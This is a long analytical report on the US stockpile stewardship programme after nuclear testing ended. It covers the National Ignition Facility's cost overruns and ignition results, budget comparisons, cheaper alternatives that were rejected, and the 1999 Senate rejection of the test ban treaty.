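The laser in Reis's 1993 plan became the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a stadium-sized building at Livermore where physicists use 192 laser beams to set off tiny fusion explosions. It is the clearest example of a large facility the government bought as part of the test-ban bargain. The NIF cost far more than officials had told Congress it would, opened years late and reached its main scientific goal ten years after the deadline, but Livermore now uses the laser to help certify a modernised warhead.

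### From laser light to fusion

The target is a hollow gold cylinder smaller than a dime. It holds a peppercorn-sized capsule of deuterium and tritium, the same gases that boost a primary. According to GAO, the laser beams heat the inner wall of the cylinder, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays heat the outside of the capsule until it blows off like rocket exhaust and drives the rest inwards. If the capsule shrinks fast enough and stays round, the fuel passes 100 million degrees Celsius and its nuclei start to fuse. The energy they release makes nearby nuclei fuse too.

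Livermore counts a shot as ignition if the fusion energy at least equals the laser energy. The ratio between them is the target gain:

gain = fusion energy released / laser energy delivered

The gain ignores the much larger amount of electricity that the laser uses.

The capsule imitates a weapon's secondary, which X-rays also compress. Scientists can study how materials behave at similar temperatures and pressures, and check their simulation codes against the results. But the energy is at least a million times smaller than a weapon's, according to the Congressional Research Service study *The National Ignition Facility* (Rowberg 2001). The laser also doesn't reproduce the explosive-driven implosion of a primary, which scientists study in Nevada.

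The NIF's best shot so far released about as much energy as 2 kilograms of TNT. This is slightly more than the four-pound limit on the hydronuclear experiments that Clinton gave up in 1995, yet the United States considers the laser legal under the treaty. *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, Garwin's 1997 article for the Arms Control Association, explains that American officials rely on a 1975 statement that exempted fusion in millimetre-sized pellets as long as a vessel safely contains the energy.

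### The promised cost and the final one

When construction began in 1997, the Energy Department expected to spend $1.2 billion and finish by 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Construction Begins on National Ignition Facility* (1997). The estimates in GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) and Rowberg's study, together with the final cost that GAO reported in 2010, show what happened next:

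| Date | Construction project | With supporting research | Completion of all 192 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 estimate | $1.07 billion | $2.07 billion | 2002 |
| 1997 estimate | $1.20 billion | $2.24 billion | 2004 |
| June 2000, department's estimate | $2.12 billion | $3.26 billion | 2008 |
| August 2000, GAO's estimate | $2.12 billion | $3.89 billion | 2008 |
| September 2000, department's estimate | $2.25 billion | $3.45 billion | 2008 |
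| Final | | $3.5 billion | March 2009 |

The original figure of $1.2 billion left out about $1 billion of supporting research, so comparing it with the final $3.5 billion wrongly suggests that the cost tripled. Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010) puts the overrun at $1.4 billion, about two-thirds of the original total with that research included.

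Officials at the department and the laboratory told GAO they had known that the budget was too low. They accepted it because they believed that Congress would not pay more and that the NIF's value to Livermore's future outweighed worries about cost. This shows that the laboratory's future influenced the figure Congress saw, but it doesn't prove that the weapons programme had no use for the laser.

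Livermore's managers then hid the problem. In December 1998 an engineer told the laboratory's laser director that the project was $100 million to $400 million over budget. By mid-March about two dozen senior managers agreed, but nobody told the outside reviewers, who called the NIF "by far the best managed" government project they had examined. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson publicly praised its budget and schedule in June 1999, and learned of the overrun in August. The laser director resigned. Richardson penalized the University of California, which ran the laboratory, by withholding at least $2 million, a small amount compared with an overrun of more than $1 billion.

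### Ignition, ten years late

Livermore originally expected ignition by 2003. In 2005 the government set up a separate campaign to achieve it. By 2010 the campaign's cost had grown from $1.6 billion to more than $2 billion, with a new deadline of September 2012. The campaign also took over about $50 million of radiation safety work, including concrete doors, that the construction project had left undone, so the building was not quite complete on its official completion date in March 2009.

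The physics was also difficult, because hot gas inside the gold cylinder can reflect the laser light or divert it from one beam into another, and the capsule then flattens instead of shrinking evenly. The 2012 deadline passed without ignition. In August 2021, a much better shot brought the laser to "the threshold of fusion ignition", according to World Nuclear News' *Laser fusion approaches the milestone of ignition*.

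The facility succeeded in December 2022, when its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15 (heise online, *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion*), a gain of about 1.5. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports yields of 5.2 megajoules in February 2024 and 8.6 megajoules on 7 April 2025. The April shot used 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, for a gain of 4.13. It was still the record in March 2026, according to the laboratory's account of that year's users' meeting.

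Livermore has since lowered the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules because debris was damaging the glass optics near the target. In *National Ignition Facility Update*, the facility's director, Brunton (2026), blamed delays in funding for repairs. Reviewers had identified the same optics as the hardest technical problem in 1999, though for a different reason. The department had dismissed the issue as one of "economics", since crews could always replace damaged glass.

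Livermore plans to raise the laser's energy to 2.6 megajoules by 2032, which it expects to produce yields above 30 megajoules. The NNSA approved the upgrade in April 2026 as a way to assess and modernise the weapons stockpile (NNSA, 2026).

### Data for the stockpile

Garwin argued in 1997 that only part of the NIF was "coupled directly to the stockpile stewardship task". He thought much of that part would serve to maintain expertise and prepare for a collapse of the test ban. Keeping weapons of the nine existing designs in working order mostly meant taking them apart, inspecting them and remaking worn components. Garwin worried that new facilities would take money and good people away from this "less exciting" work.

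Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director, made the laboratory's case in a letter to Richardson in May 2000, which Rowberg summarises. Tarter said that no other machine could reach the temperatures and densities needed to better understand nuclear explosions, that the laboratories also needed the NIF to validate their new codes, and that ignition was essential for both purposes. Tarter and Garwin could both be right, because engineers may not need a complete understanding of nuclear explosions to keep nine tested designs working.

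The other two weapons laboratories were closer to Garwin's view. The deputy head of the weapons programme at Los Alamos told GAO in 2000 that the NIF should stop at 48 beams, enough for about 80% of the experiments the programme needed. Sandia's weapons chief also wanted to start with a smaller laser. Both laboratories had a financial interest in a smaller NIF, since Richardson planned to pay for the overrun from the budget they shared with Livermore. But even Livermore's former head of nuclear weapons work thought the stockpile would be safe and reliable without the NIF, though at slightly more risk.

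The government's behaviour also supports Garwin. In 2006 NNSA warned Congress that failing to achieve ignition might reduce confidence in the weapons. But by 2010 officials had certified the stockpile for 15 years without the laser, and they kept certifying it during the ten years after the missed deadline, so ignition was not a condition of certification. Shots without ignition were still useful, and in September 2009 scientists began using them to study how weapon materials respond to intense radiation.

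The best evidence for Livermore's side is a NIF experiment on 1 October 2025, which largely answered two objections from 2001. Los Alamos had thought the NIF would be of limited use without ignition and experiments on plutonium, and Sandia had complained that it could not show whether a weapon would survive radiation from a nearby nuclear explosion. In the 2025 experiment, scientists exposed small plutonium samples from an old W87-0 pit and a new W87-1 pit to neutrons from a 3.6-megajoule fusion shot, then examined the damage. Brunton says the shot supported the certification of the W87-1. Before 1992, exposing plutonium to neutrons from a fusion explosion would have required an underground test.

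But the W87-1 is a modernised weapon with newly made pits, and Garwin was writing about maintaining the designs of 1997. In 2009 JASON found that existing refurbishment methods could keep the deployed weapons going for decades with no expected loss of confidence. NNSA repeated the objection that old materials were getting harder to copy, and said that ignition would help it judge changes. The case for the laser, like the case for the large computers, is stronger if the government alters its weapons than if it copies them.

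In 2000 the department planned to devote about 85% of the NIF's experiments to weapons physics. That plan predates the building's completion by nine years, so it doesn't show how the laser has actually been used, though people often cite it as evidence of the laser's purpose. A count of shots would also be hard to interpret, because the same ignition experiment can help both a weapons designer and someone who wants to build a power station.

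### Recruitment

Officials were open about the second justification, which was recruitment. In 1997 Mosher described attracting new talent as a critical goal of the stewardship programme, and Clinton's Safeguard B promised modern laboratories for the same purpose. Although the NIF's official purpose was to replace nuclear tests, by 2001 GAO thought that further delays to it would hurt weapons research mainly by making it harder to hire good scientists.

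Scientists want to use the laser. The research projects for 2026 include studies of black holes, white dwarfs and the interiors of planets, and their leaders include scientists from MIT, Stanford and Imperial College. More than 150 people attended the users' meeting early that year. Brunton lists training the next generation of scientists among the facility's priorities.

This suggests that the NIF is popular, but the argument for it as a recruiting tool depends on how many of these people go on to work on weapons, and whether they would have done so without it. A black hole specialist who visits for one experiment doesn't help to certify a warhead. The argument is more convincing for Livermore's own designers, who have to predict what a capsule will do and then test the prediction, much as their predecessors did with bombs in Nevada.

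Mello, Lichterman and Weida replied in Issues in Science and Technology that these skills are much more useful for developing new weapons than for maintaining old ones. If the aim was recruitment, the laser didn't obviously need all 192 beams at once. A review panel in May 2000 supported the full laser but wanted the first 48 beams running as soon as possible, partly to attract and keep the best scientists.

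### Fusion energy

Supporters also presented the NIF as a step towards fusion power. *Switch "on" the National Ignition Facility*, a Laser Focus World article from the 1990s debate, argued that ignition would "lay the scientific foundation" for commercial power stations.

Garwin calculated that a typical power plant would have to release the energy of about 100 kilograms of high explosive every tenth of a second. The NIF's record shot released about a fiftieth of that, and the laser needs hours between shots. Rowberg warned in 2001 that this type of laser was unlikely to suit a power plant, so engineers would have to develop something else even if the NIF succeeded.

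Companies are now trying to do that. Inertia, based in Livermore, wants to scale up the technology for the power grid, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *World's 1st fusion factory in Livermore aims to be clean energy source* (2026). In August 2026, NNSA agreed to work with another company, Pacific Fusion, which was starting to build a research campus in Albuquerque (NNSA, 2026). These firms may eventually make something valuable from the results, but energy was always a secondary purpose, and Rowberg thought the NIF's cost would be hard to justify on civilian science alone.

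### Why nobody cancelled it

In 1994 opponents could still slow the project. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Livermore’s Hope for Giant Laser Ignites Protests*, two local congressmen had become less enthusiastic about the laser, and O'Leary ordered her staff to answer a long list of questions about it.

In September 1999, after the overrun became public, Congress had a better reason to stop the NIF. It told the department to produce a new budget and schedule by June 2000 or a plan for ending the project. The department sent interim figures but no termination plan. House appropriators wrote that they lacked "an adequate basis for additional appropriations", as the American Institute of Physics reported. In October 2000, Congress gave the NIF $199.1 million, up from an original request of $74.1 million. Of the increase, $60 million was new money, although Richardson had promised that taxpayers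 would not pay extra.

Congress held back about $69 million until NNSA had considered a laser with 48 or 96 beams. In April 2001 NNSA recommended building all 192 beams, partly because pausing construction and finishing later would cost more than building without a break. NNSA was assuming that the government would eventually finish the laser. Sandia's weapons chief had wanted to run a smaller laser before the government decided whether to invest more. Congress paid the next year's request in full, and the final spending agreement did not mention the overrun.

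The overrun is weak evidence about the bargain, because NNSA's projects often go over budget. Overruns on its major construction projects rose from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion between 2023 and 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). The bargain does more to explain why the NIF survived. Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a partly dug particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993 as its costs rose, but no treaty depended on that project.

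The American Physical Society's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and US National Security* explains that the laboratory directors had tied their support for the test ban to a package that included the NIF. Cancelling it would therefore have meant taking back part of what they had received. Rowberg thought that trouble with the NIF could make the treaty harder to ratify. Livermore had the best information about whether the project was failing, but it also had the most to lose if Congress learned that it was.

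Stopping at 48 beams would probably have meant giving up on ignition, since the first success took more energy than the 1.8 megajoules the full laser was originally designed to deliver. But nobody knew in 2000 that the full laser would work, and some Los Alamos scientists put its chances at 50%. Whether it was worth finishing depended on what else the laboratories could have done with the money. GAO found that Richardson had settled on a new budget without working out which other parts of the stewardship programme he would have to cut.

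## What stewardship has cost, and the cheaper programme that was rejected

In May 1997 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the official stewardship and production plan would cost $61.2 billion from fiscal 1997 to 2010, or about $4.4 billion a year. The government would have spent most of this money even without a test ban, because a country that tests its weapons still needs laboratories and factories. The office found that a stripped-down programme would have saved only about 5%, while critics thought the government could save more than half.

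### The 1997 estimate

Mosher's paper for the budget office described the plan as two roughly equal efforts. Stewardship covered research at the laboratories and the Nevada site, while stockpile management covered inspecting weapons, making parts and producing tritium, the gas that boosts a primary. In fiscal 1997 stewardship received $1.7 billion and management $1.9 billion, and running the programme from headquarters and field offices cost another $300 million.

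The $61.2 billion includes about $5.3 billion that the Energy Department had not requested. The department's long-term plan included a particle accelerator to make tritium, but its 1998 budget left out most of the cost of building it, so Mosher added that cost to the total.

People disagreed about whether this was high by historical standards. Mosher calculated that average spending, adjusted for inflation and excluding tritium, would be 13% below the average since 1948. The Los Alamos Study Group wrote that the programme's cost "greatly exceeds" the Cold War average. Both used $3.7 billion a year as the historical average, but the group compared it with $4.5 billion a year plus $1.5 billion for waste management, apparently without adjusting for future inflation.

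Mosher's more careful comparison still shows that the United States planned to spend almost as much on looking after old weapons as it had spent on designing and building new ones. Supporters of the plan replied that each dollar bought less than it used to because of environmental and safety rules.

### Spending since then

Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997. The last column converts each budget into approximate 2026 prices.

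| Fiscal year | Weapons budget | In 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1995, appropriated | $3.2 billion | $7 billion |
| 1997, appropriated | $3.9 billion | $8 billion |
| 2000, requested | $4.5 billion | $9 billion |
| 2025, appropriated | $19.3 billion | $20 billion |
| 2026, appropriated | $20.4 billion | $20 billion |
| 2026, with money from a 2025 budget law | $24.3 billion | $24 billion |
| 2027, requested | $27.4 billion | $27 billion |

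The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) gives the figures for 2026 and 2027. The 2025 law provided an extra $3.9 billion, most of which NNSA expected to commit in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the House Appropriations Committee proposed only $22.1 billion. Congress had not settled the final amount by mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill.

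The regular budget for 2026 is therefore about two and a half times the 1997 budget after inflation. The comparison is rough because the 2026 account includes $1.9 billion for site security, information technology and cybersecurity, some of which the department may have funded from other accounts in 1997.

Little or none of the increase went to research. Stewardship received $1.7 billion in 1997, or about $3.5 billion in 2026 prices. The nearest equivalent in the 2026 budget, stockpile research, technology and engineering, received $3.3 billion. Some of the laboratories' running costs now appear under infrastructure, so research spending may have grown a little, but its share of the weapons budget has fallen from 42% to 16%.

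Most of the growth has been in factories, infrastructure and new versions of warheads. The Department of Energy has requested $4.9 billion for plutonium work in fiscal 2027, mainly to make new pits. Adjusted for inflation, that is more than half of the entire 1997 weapons budget.

### How much of this is the price of the ban?

Mosher warned that his figures were not an estimate of what the treaty cost. A rough estimate is still possible from the budget lines that the government created or expanded because testing had stopped. These are the main ones in his figures for fiscal 1997:

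| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laser fusion, including the National Ignition Facility (NIF) | $370 million |
| Faster computers and new weapons codes | $152 million |
| New test facilities and other construction | $90 million |
| Staying ready to test in Nevada | $65 million |
| Better ways of inspecting weapons | $55 million |
| Total | About $730 million |

This total is too high in one respect, because the laboratories already had fusion lasers and fast computers when they were still testing. But it leaves out the cost of the scientists who moved from preparing tests to studying old weapons. Under the widest definition, all $1.7 billion of stewardship research is a cost of the ban.

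In 2026 prices, this is about $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year. The 2026 budget gives a similar range, from $1.7 billion for simulation and laser fusion together to $3.3 billion for the whole research budget. The cost of replacing tests has apparently changed little in 30 years, even though the arsenal's cost has risen sharply.

The government also saved money by not testing. In 1980 Carter's White House expected eight to ten extra tests a year to cost about $100 million in total, or roughly $20 million per test in 1997 prices. At that rate, five tests a year, about the pace Congress allowed in 1992, would have cost $100 million, and twenty a year would have cost $400 million. These estimates are for adding tests to an existing programme, so they leave out most of the cost of keeping the Nevada site open.

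Subtracting them leaves a net price of $300 million to $1.6 billion for 1997. The true figure is probably in the lower half of that range, because $1.6 billion would be right only if the laboratories would have employed no weapons researchers had testing continued.

Critics of stewardship argued that the country could have shrunk the laboratories once it stopped designing new weapons. In their view, the price of the laboratories' consent to a test ban was the difference in cost between the official programme and the smallest one that would have kept the weapons working.

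### Four alternatives

Mosher examined four alternatives to the official plan. Two changed the number of weapons, which had little effect on the cost. The official plan assumed that the United States would reduce its deployed strategic warheads to about 3,500 under START II, a treaty with Russia. Keeping about 8,500 would have added only $1.5 billion by 2010. Cutting to 1,000 would have saved $6.5 billion, but $5.8 billion of that came from delaying tritium production.

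A laboratory needs much the same experts and equipment for 1,000 warheads as for 8,500, and a factory must be able to make every part of each type of warhead. Only about 9% of the 1997 stockpile management budget went to making new components and rebuilding and maintaining weapons.

The other two alternatives would have changed the programme itself. The first was a leaner version of the official plan. Los Alamos would have taken over most nuclear design work, and Livermore's weapons work would have shrunk to about a third of its size over five years. The three laboratories would have lost about 2,000 jobs, a quarter of their stewardship staff. Livermore would still have got the NIF. The government would have stopped all test preparation and experiments in Nevada, and paid commercial reactor operators to make tritium.

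The second was minimal stewardship, which would have made the same cuts to Livermore and Nevada and also cancelled every new test facility except an X-ray machine that Los Alamos was already building. If scientists couldn't tell whether a part's ageing mattered, a factory would have replaced the part. The government would have spent 20% more on new inspection methods. It would also have built the accelerator, because many supporters of minimal stewardship worried that using civilian reactors for weapons would set a bad example to other countries.

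| Saving by 2010 | Leaner official plan | Minimal stewardship |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking Livermore's weapons work | $2.09 billion | $2.09 billion |
| Ending test readiness in Nevada | $0.91 billion | $0.91 billion |
| Cancelling the NIF | None | $0.93 billion |
| Cancelling other new facilities | $0.03 billion | $0.49 billion |
| Using commercial reactors for tritium | $5.42 billion | None |
| More inspection | None | −$0.17 billion |
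| More replacement parts | None | −$0.91 billion |
| Total (rounded separately) | $8.44 billion | $3.33 billion |
| Share of the official plan | 14% | 5% |

### Why cancelling the facilities saved so little

New buildings accounted for less than 10% of the stewardship budget. Most of the rest paid for running the three laboratories. Minimal stewardship would have kept about three-quarters of the staff. It would have saved $1.4 billion on facilities but spent $1.1 billion on extra parts and inspections.

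The estimate probably understates the savings from cancelling the NIF laser. It includes the $930 million still to be spent on construction but not the running costs, which the department expected to be $116 million a year from 2003. Mosher presumably assumed that scientists would spend similar sums using Livermore's older laser instead. Cancelling the NIF would also have avoided the construction overrun.

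Mosher's figure for computing was too low as well. He assumed the new computing initiative would cost a little over $200 million a year, but by 1999 the department expected to spend $754 million on weapons computing in fiscal 2003, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Minimal stewardship would have kept the initiative, but the department would have found it harder to justify such rapid growth with few new experiments to check the codes against.

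On the other hand, replacement parts may have been much more expensive than Mosher thought. He assumed, as an upper limit, that minimal stewardship would double the production of pits and secondaries, at a cost of no more than $110 million a year. The department believed it could equip Los Alamos to make up to 50 pits a year for $500 million to $600 million. It now wants to make 80 a year at two sites, and its request for 2027 alone includes $1.9 billion for the new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina.

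These pits are partly for new and modernised warheads, which minimal stewardship would not have built. But a policy of replacing any doubtful part needs a factory that can make it, and pit factories have proved very expensive. Minimal stewardship would therefore have been cheap only if the old pits lasted. Mello, Lichterman and Weida cited studies that estimated a pit's life at 50 years or more, while Mosher reported that the laboratories did not yet know how long pits would last.

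### Tritium

Almost two-thirds of the cheaper plan's saving came from tritium, which has little to do with a test ban. About half of any tritium supply decays in 12 years, so every country with boosted weapons has to keep making it. The United States closed its last tritium reactor in 1988.

Mosher estimated that the tritium accelerator would cost $5.4 billion to build and $180 million a year to run. Commercial reactors could produce the tritium for about $50 million a year, after a $600 million investment that the department planned to make anyway. Excluding any savings from the choice of tritium source, the leaner plan would have saved $3.0 billion and minimal stewardship $3.3 billion. Minimal stewardship with commercial reactors would have saved almost $8.8 billion.

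The government eventually chose the cheaper way to make tritium. According to the Department of Energy, NNSA now makes it in two reactors that belong to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The government thus made the leaner plan's largest saving without shrinking Livermore or closing the Nevada site.

### A claim of $2.6 billion a year

In 1999 Mello, Lichterman and Weida calculated that the department could cut its weapons budget by $2.6 billion a year, or 57% of its request for fiscal 2000. Mosher's minimal stewardship would have saved about $260 million a year, a tenth as much, although both proposals relied on inspecting weapons and replacing worn parts.

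The two estimates differ mainly in what they keep. The critics would have cut any work useful only for designing new weapons or making unnecessary changes to old ones, and they thought existing computers were good enough. Mosher kept the computing initiative and most of the laboratories' staff. The critics also expected the nuclear parts to stay sound for decades, while Mosher doubled the production of replacements. Mosher included the accelerator for making tritium, whereas the critics would have put off making tritium for about 12 years by recycling it from retired warheads, including thousands that the United States was keeping in case Russia broke its agreements.

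Mosher had expected stewardship research to cost about $1.6 billion a year once NIF spending had peaked, so even abolishing it would not have saved $2.6 billion. The critics must also have been counting on deep cuts to production. They only outlined their calculations in the article, so their total is hard to check.

They did agree with Mosher that the number of weapons made little difference. Reducing the arsenal to between 350 and 1,000 warheads raised their estimate of the department's savings from $2.6 billion to $2.8 billion a year, and abolishing nuclear weapons by 2015 raised it to only $3.0 billion. (The Pentagon would have saved much more, because it pays for the missiles, submarines and bombers.)

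Mosher's estimate is better documented, but he chose the size of the cuts to Livermore "for illustrative purposes". Neither he nor the critics, at least in their article, worked out how many people the weapons needed. A proper estimate would list the necessary inspections, calculations and repairs, then count the staff for each. Without such an estimate, it is reasonable to think the government could have saved more than $260 million a year, but there is little basis for a figure as high as $2.6 billion.

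### Would the minimal programme have worked?

The Energy Department argued that the existing facilities were "inadequate to provide the data necessary" for deciding whether an ageing part needed replacing. If a laboratory found a fault it couldn't assess, it might lose confidence in the weapon and ask for a nuclear test, so on this view the cheaper programme put the ban at risk. The department also worried that the cheaper programme would offer too little interesting work to attract good scientists.

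Supporters replied that the primary, the part most likely to cause trouble, would get as much attention as in the official plan, since Los Alamos would still have its X-ray machine. Secondaries seldom developed faults, and a fault there would probably reduce the yield rather than cause complete failure. They also doubted that the new facilities could answer the most important questions about ageing.

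The directors certified the stockpile for years without ignition, which gives some support to the case for the cheaper programme. It is weaker evidence for cutting the staff, because the directors still had two full design laboratories to advise them.

The political case against minimal stewardship was stronger than the technical one. On Mosher's figures, the president would have saved about 5% by cancelling projects that the laboratory directors were counting on and removing most of Livermore's weapons work, but he would have risked losing the directors' support for the treaty. Few presidents would have thought that worthwhile. But if the critics' figures were right, keeping the directors' support cost more than $2 billion a year, and Congress should at least have asked for a detailed estimate of what the alternative would cost.

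### Keeping the ability to design weapons

Opponents of stewardship often worried less about the money than about what the laboratories would do with it. Veiluva, Burroughs and two colleagues made this case for the Western States Legal Foundation and Greenpeace before the treaty was finished. Their *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime* (1995) argued that advanced experiments would let the nuclear powers go on developing weapons after they stopped exploding them. The four authors thought this broke a promise in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race.

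It was easy to find evidence that the government wanted to keep the ability to develop new nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's review of nuclear policy had told the Energy Department to "maintain capability to design, fabricate and certify new warheads" without underground tests. A Sandia planning document from October 1994 described continuing to develop advanced weapons without necessarily producing them in quantity.

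Mello, Lichterman and Weida added that changes to the weapons would reduce confidence in them, because nobody could test the new versions. The laboratories could then cite the doubts they had created to argue for more money or a return to testing.

Defenders of the programme could reply that a government can't easily keep the skill of judging old weapons while giving up the skill of designing new ones, and that new designs would still be hard to trust without tests. The government also wanted to keep some design ability in case another country left the treaty and started an arms race.

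The critics were right that the ability to design new weapons would survive and that a later government would use it. The Department of Energy has requested $1.1 billion for fiscal 2027 for the W93, a new warhead for submarine missiles, and $100 million for future weapons that are still unnamed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* reports that NNSA is also reorganising its research to include a "rapid and advanced capabilities" programme. The request includes $499 million for that programme, which will design and build prototypes among other work. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would authorise up to two new or modified weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

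Their warning about testing has not come true so far. The 2027 request contains no line for nuclear explosive tests, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Minimal stewardship would probably have made the present programmes slower and harder to start, since the country would have had fewer designers and no NIF. But a later Congress could have paid to rebuild what an earlier one had cut, so minimal stewardship could not have prevented these programmes permanently.

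### Spreading knowledge

The critics also feared that stewardship would help other countries build better bombs. Mello, Lichterman and Weida argued that a country with an advanced laser fusion programme would learn a good deal about weapons design, and that American laboratories might spread this knowledge through publications and joint work. They worried in particular about research on "pure" fusion weapons, which would need no plutonium or uranium. The Los Alamos Study Group expected pressure to share equipment and data with Russia and other rivals to get them to accept the treaty too.

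Some of this cooperation was already happening. Veiluva and colleagues described American work with Britain and Russia on machines that use huge pulses of electricity to imitate the effects of a nuclear explosion.

The risk probably comes more from countries that already have nuclear weapons than from those trying to build a first one. A first bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium and a working fission design, and a giant laser helps with neither. Supporters of making tritium in commercial reactors argued similarly that by the time a country can use tritium to improve its weapons, the effort to stop it from getting the bomb has already failed.

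### Foreign complaints

India objected that computer simulations and new experiments would let the United States get round the treaty's purpose, and named the NIF as an example. According to Mello, Lichterman and Weida, India later cited the American programme as one justification for its own nuclear tests, and the European Parliament condemned parts of the programme.

India's complaint mattered because the treaty cannot enter into force until India ratifies it. But India also bordered a nuclear-armed China and had a long dispute with Pakistan, so a smaller American programme might not have changed its decision. The complaint was still fair, because a country with few tests on record and no comparable laboratories would lose more from a ban than the United States, which had a thousand tests to draw on and the money to study them.

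Generous funding reassured the laboratory directors, and through them the Senate, that the weapons would keep working, but it also gave other countries reason to think the United States had given up very little. Supporters of minimal stewardship put more weight on persuading those countries, and wanted the United States to prove its commitment by cutting its ability to design weapons. But without some programme the directors might have opposed the treaty, and India would then have had an even better reason to stay out.

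### France

France is a useful comparison because its president needs only an ordinary parliamentary majority to ratify a treaty. It carried out its last few tests between June 1995 and January 1996, then turned to simulation. According to Veiluva and colleagues, French weapons scientists were already planning a laser similar to the NIF with help from Livermore by April 1995, and the two sides had worked together on laser fusion since 1981.

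The French therefore wanted a similar facility even though they did not have to win over two-thirds of a sceptical Senate. This counts against the view that the American laser was built only to win votes. It is weaker evidence that either country needed one, because French weapons scientists also had an interest in getting a large new laser, and they had been taking advice from the laboratory that most wanted to build its own.

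## What the money bought: the 1999 Senate vote and the moratorium since

Clinton sent the test ban treaty to the Senate in September 1997. *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* (Ellis 1999) reported Energy Secretary Richardson's testimony that the government had spent $28 billion on stewardship between 1992 and October 1999. All three laboratory directors were working within the ban, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the treaty with Clinton's safeguards attached, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. The United States has still not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and the stewardship programme, which was meant to help get the treaty ratified, has continued without ratification.

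### What the directors would and would not promise

Senator Thad Cochran, a Mississippi Republican, held a hearing on the programme in October 1997. His staff had interviewed senior officials at the laboratories and the Energy Department, and he read out some of their remarks without naming them. One official called stewardship "our best attempt, though it might not be enough". Another did not know how anyone would know if it had failed. According to the hearing transcript, *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 1997), nearly all the officials interviewed would have preferred to delay joining the treaty until the programme was further along.

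Cochran was sceptical of the treaty, and his staff chose the quotations. But the directors said much the same under their own names on 7 October 1999, six days before the vote.

Bruce Tarter of Livermore was the most hopeful. In *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1999), he gave the programme an "excellent chance" of success but added that it was "not a sure thing". The laboratories had about ten years to finish the new tools while people with test experience were still there to train their successors and judge their work. The laboratories had seen no catastrophic ageing, though each refurbishment had taken more work than expected.

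John Browne, who had succeeded Hecker at Los Alamos, was confident that a "fully supported and sustained program" could maintain the weapons. But *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* (Browne, 1999) also listed the trends that were reducing his confidence each year: budgets below plan, more defects to resolve, a heavier workload and new unfunded duties. Browne also asked what "tripwire" would lead a director to recommend a test, and admitted that the laboratories had no definite answer.

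Paul Robinson of Sandia had the most doubts. He told the senators that giving up tests meant having "to live with uncertainty" (Robinson 1999, *Statement of C. Paul Robinson*). The directors had called stewardship the best way to maintain the weapons without testing, but he thought this was partly a tautology, because the government had told them to consider only options without testing. He could not guarantee that the programme would succeed, or that anyone could prove it had. He saw no serious difficulty for Sandia's own work on the non-nuclear parts, as long as funding for staff and test facilities continued.

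Opponents of the treaty could use these honest answers. In her *Senate Floor Speech*, Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison quoted General Shalikashvili, who had found the directors convinced they could do the job but unable to guarantee it. Hecker had told the general the same thing in 1995. Shalikashvili thought this answer was good enough to support a ban, but many senators saw it as a reason to vote against the treaty.

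The directors' conditions also gave senators no particular reason to ratify the treaty. Browne wanted a sustained national commitment "with or without nuclear testing", so a senator could fund the whole programme and still vote against ratification.

### How Schlesinger used the unfinished programme

James Schlesinger had forwarded the directors' objections to a test ban when he was Carter's energy secretary. At Cochran's hearing he praised stewardship and asked Congress to pay for it, then argued against the treaty because the program was unfinished.

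Schlesinger argued that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline under a permanent ban, because parts age and their replacements are never quite identical. Stewardship might slow the decline but would not prevent it. The new facilities would not be fully available for ten years, and the experiments would take years more, so the Senate was being asked to give up testing permanently before anyone could know how well the substitute worked. By the time the results came in, the people judging them would never have designed or tested a weapon, which Schlesinger called "an extended unlearning curve".

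He also thought the laboratories had answered the wrong question. The government had asked them only how to manage without tests. If anyone had asked how to get the most confidence in the weapons, he said, the answer would have included occasional tests of one or two kilotons.

Schlesinger conceded that a loss of confidence would matter little if the weapons existed only to deter attacks on the country itself. But the United States had also promised to protect its NATO allies and Japan, and he thought allies who came to doubt American weapons might build their own.

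In October 1999 he and five other former defense secretaries, including Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, made a stronger claim in a letter to the Senate leaders (*Former Defense Chiefs Oppose Pact*, Washington Times, 1999). They wrote that the programme would not be mature for at least ten years, and that "we will never know whether we should trust" it without nuclear tests to calibrate the new methods.

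These two objections lead to different conclusions. If the programme only needed ten more years, the Senate could postpone the vote. If no substitute can be trusted without nuclear tests, postponing it is pointless, and no amount of money for stewardship would make a permanent ban acceptable. The second objection has some force, but it applies most strongly to weapons that differ from the tested ones. The secretaries compared the warheads to American torpedoes of the Second World War, which often failed because the Navy had not tested them adequately. The comparison is poor because the laboratories had tested every type of warhead in the stockpile before 1992.

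General John Vessey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had an objection that stewardship could not meet even in principle, because it preserved old designs and he wanted new weapons for new threats, with a few small tests if necessary. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record, he estimated that after 20 years and about $100 billion the country would have "restored" weapons that were probably safe but not modern, with designs at least 30 years old.

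### Why the treaty lost

John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, had three objections to the treaty. Two concerned verification and the spread of nuclear weapons. Defense Secretary William Cohen had confirmed that the United States could not detect the smallest tests, and an inspection would need the approval of 30 countries. Warner also doubted that a ban would do much to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

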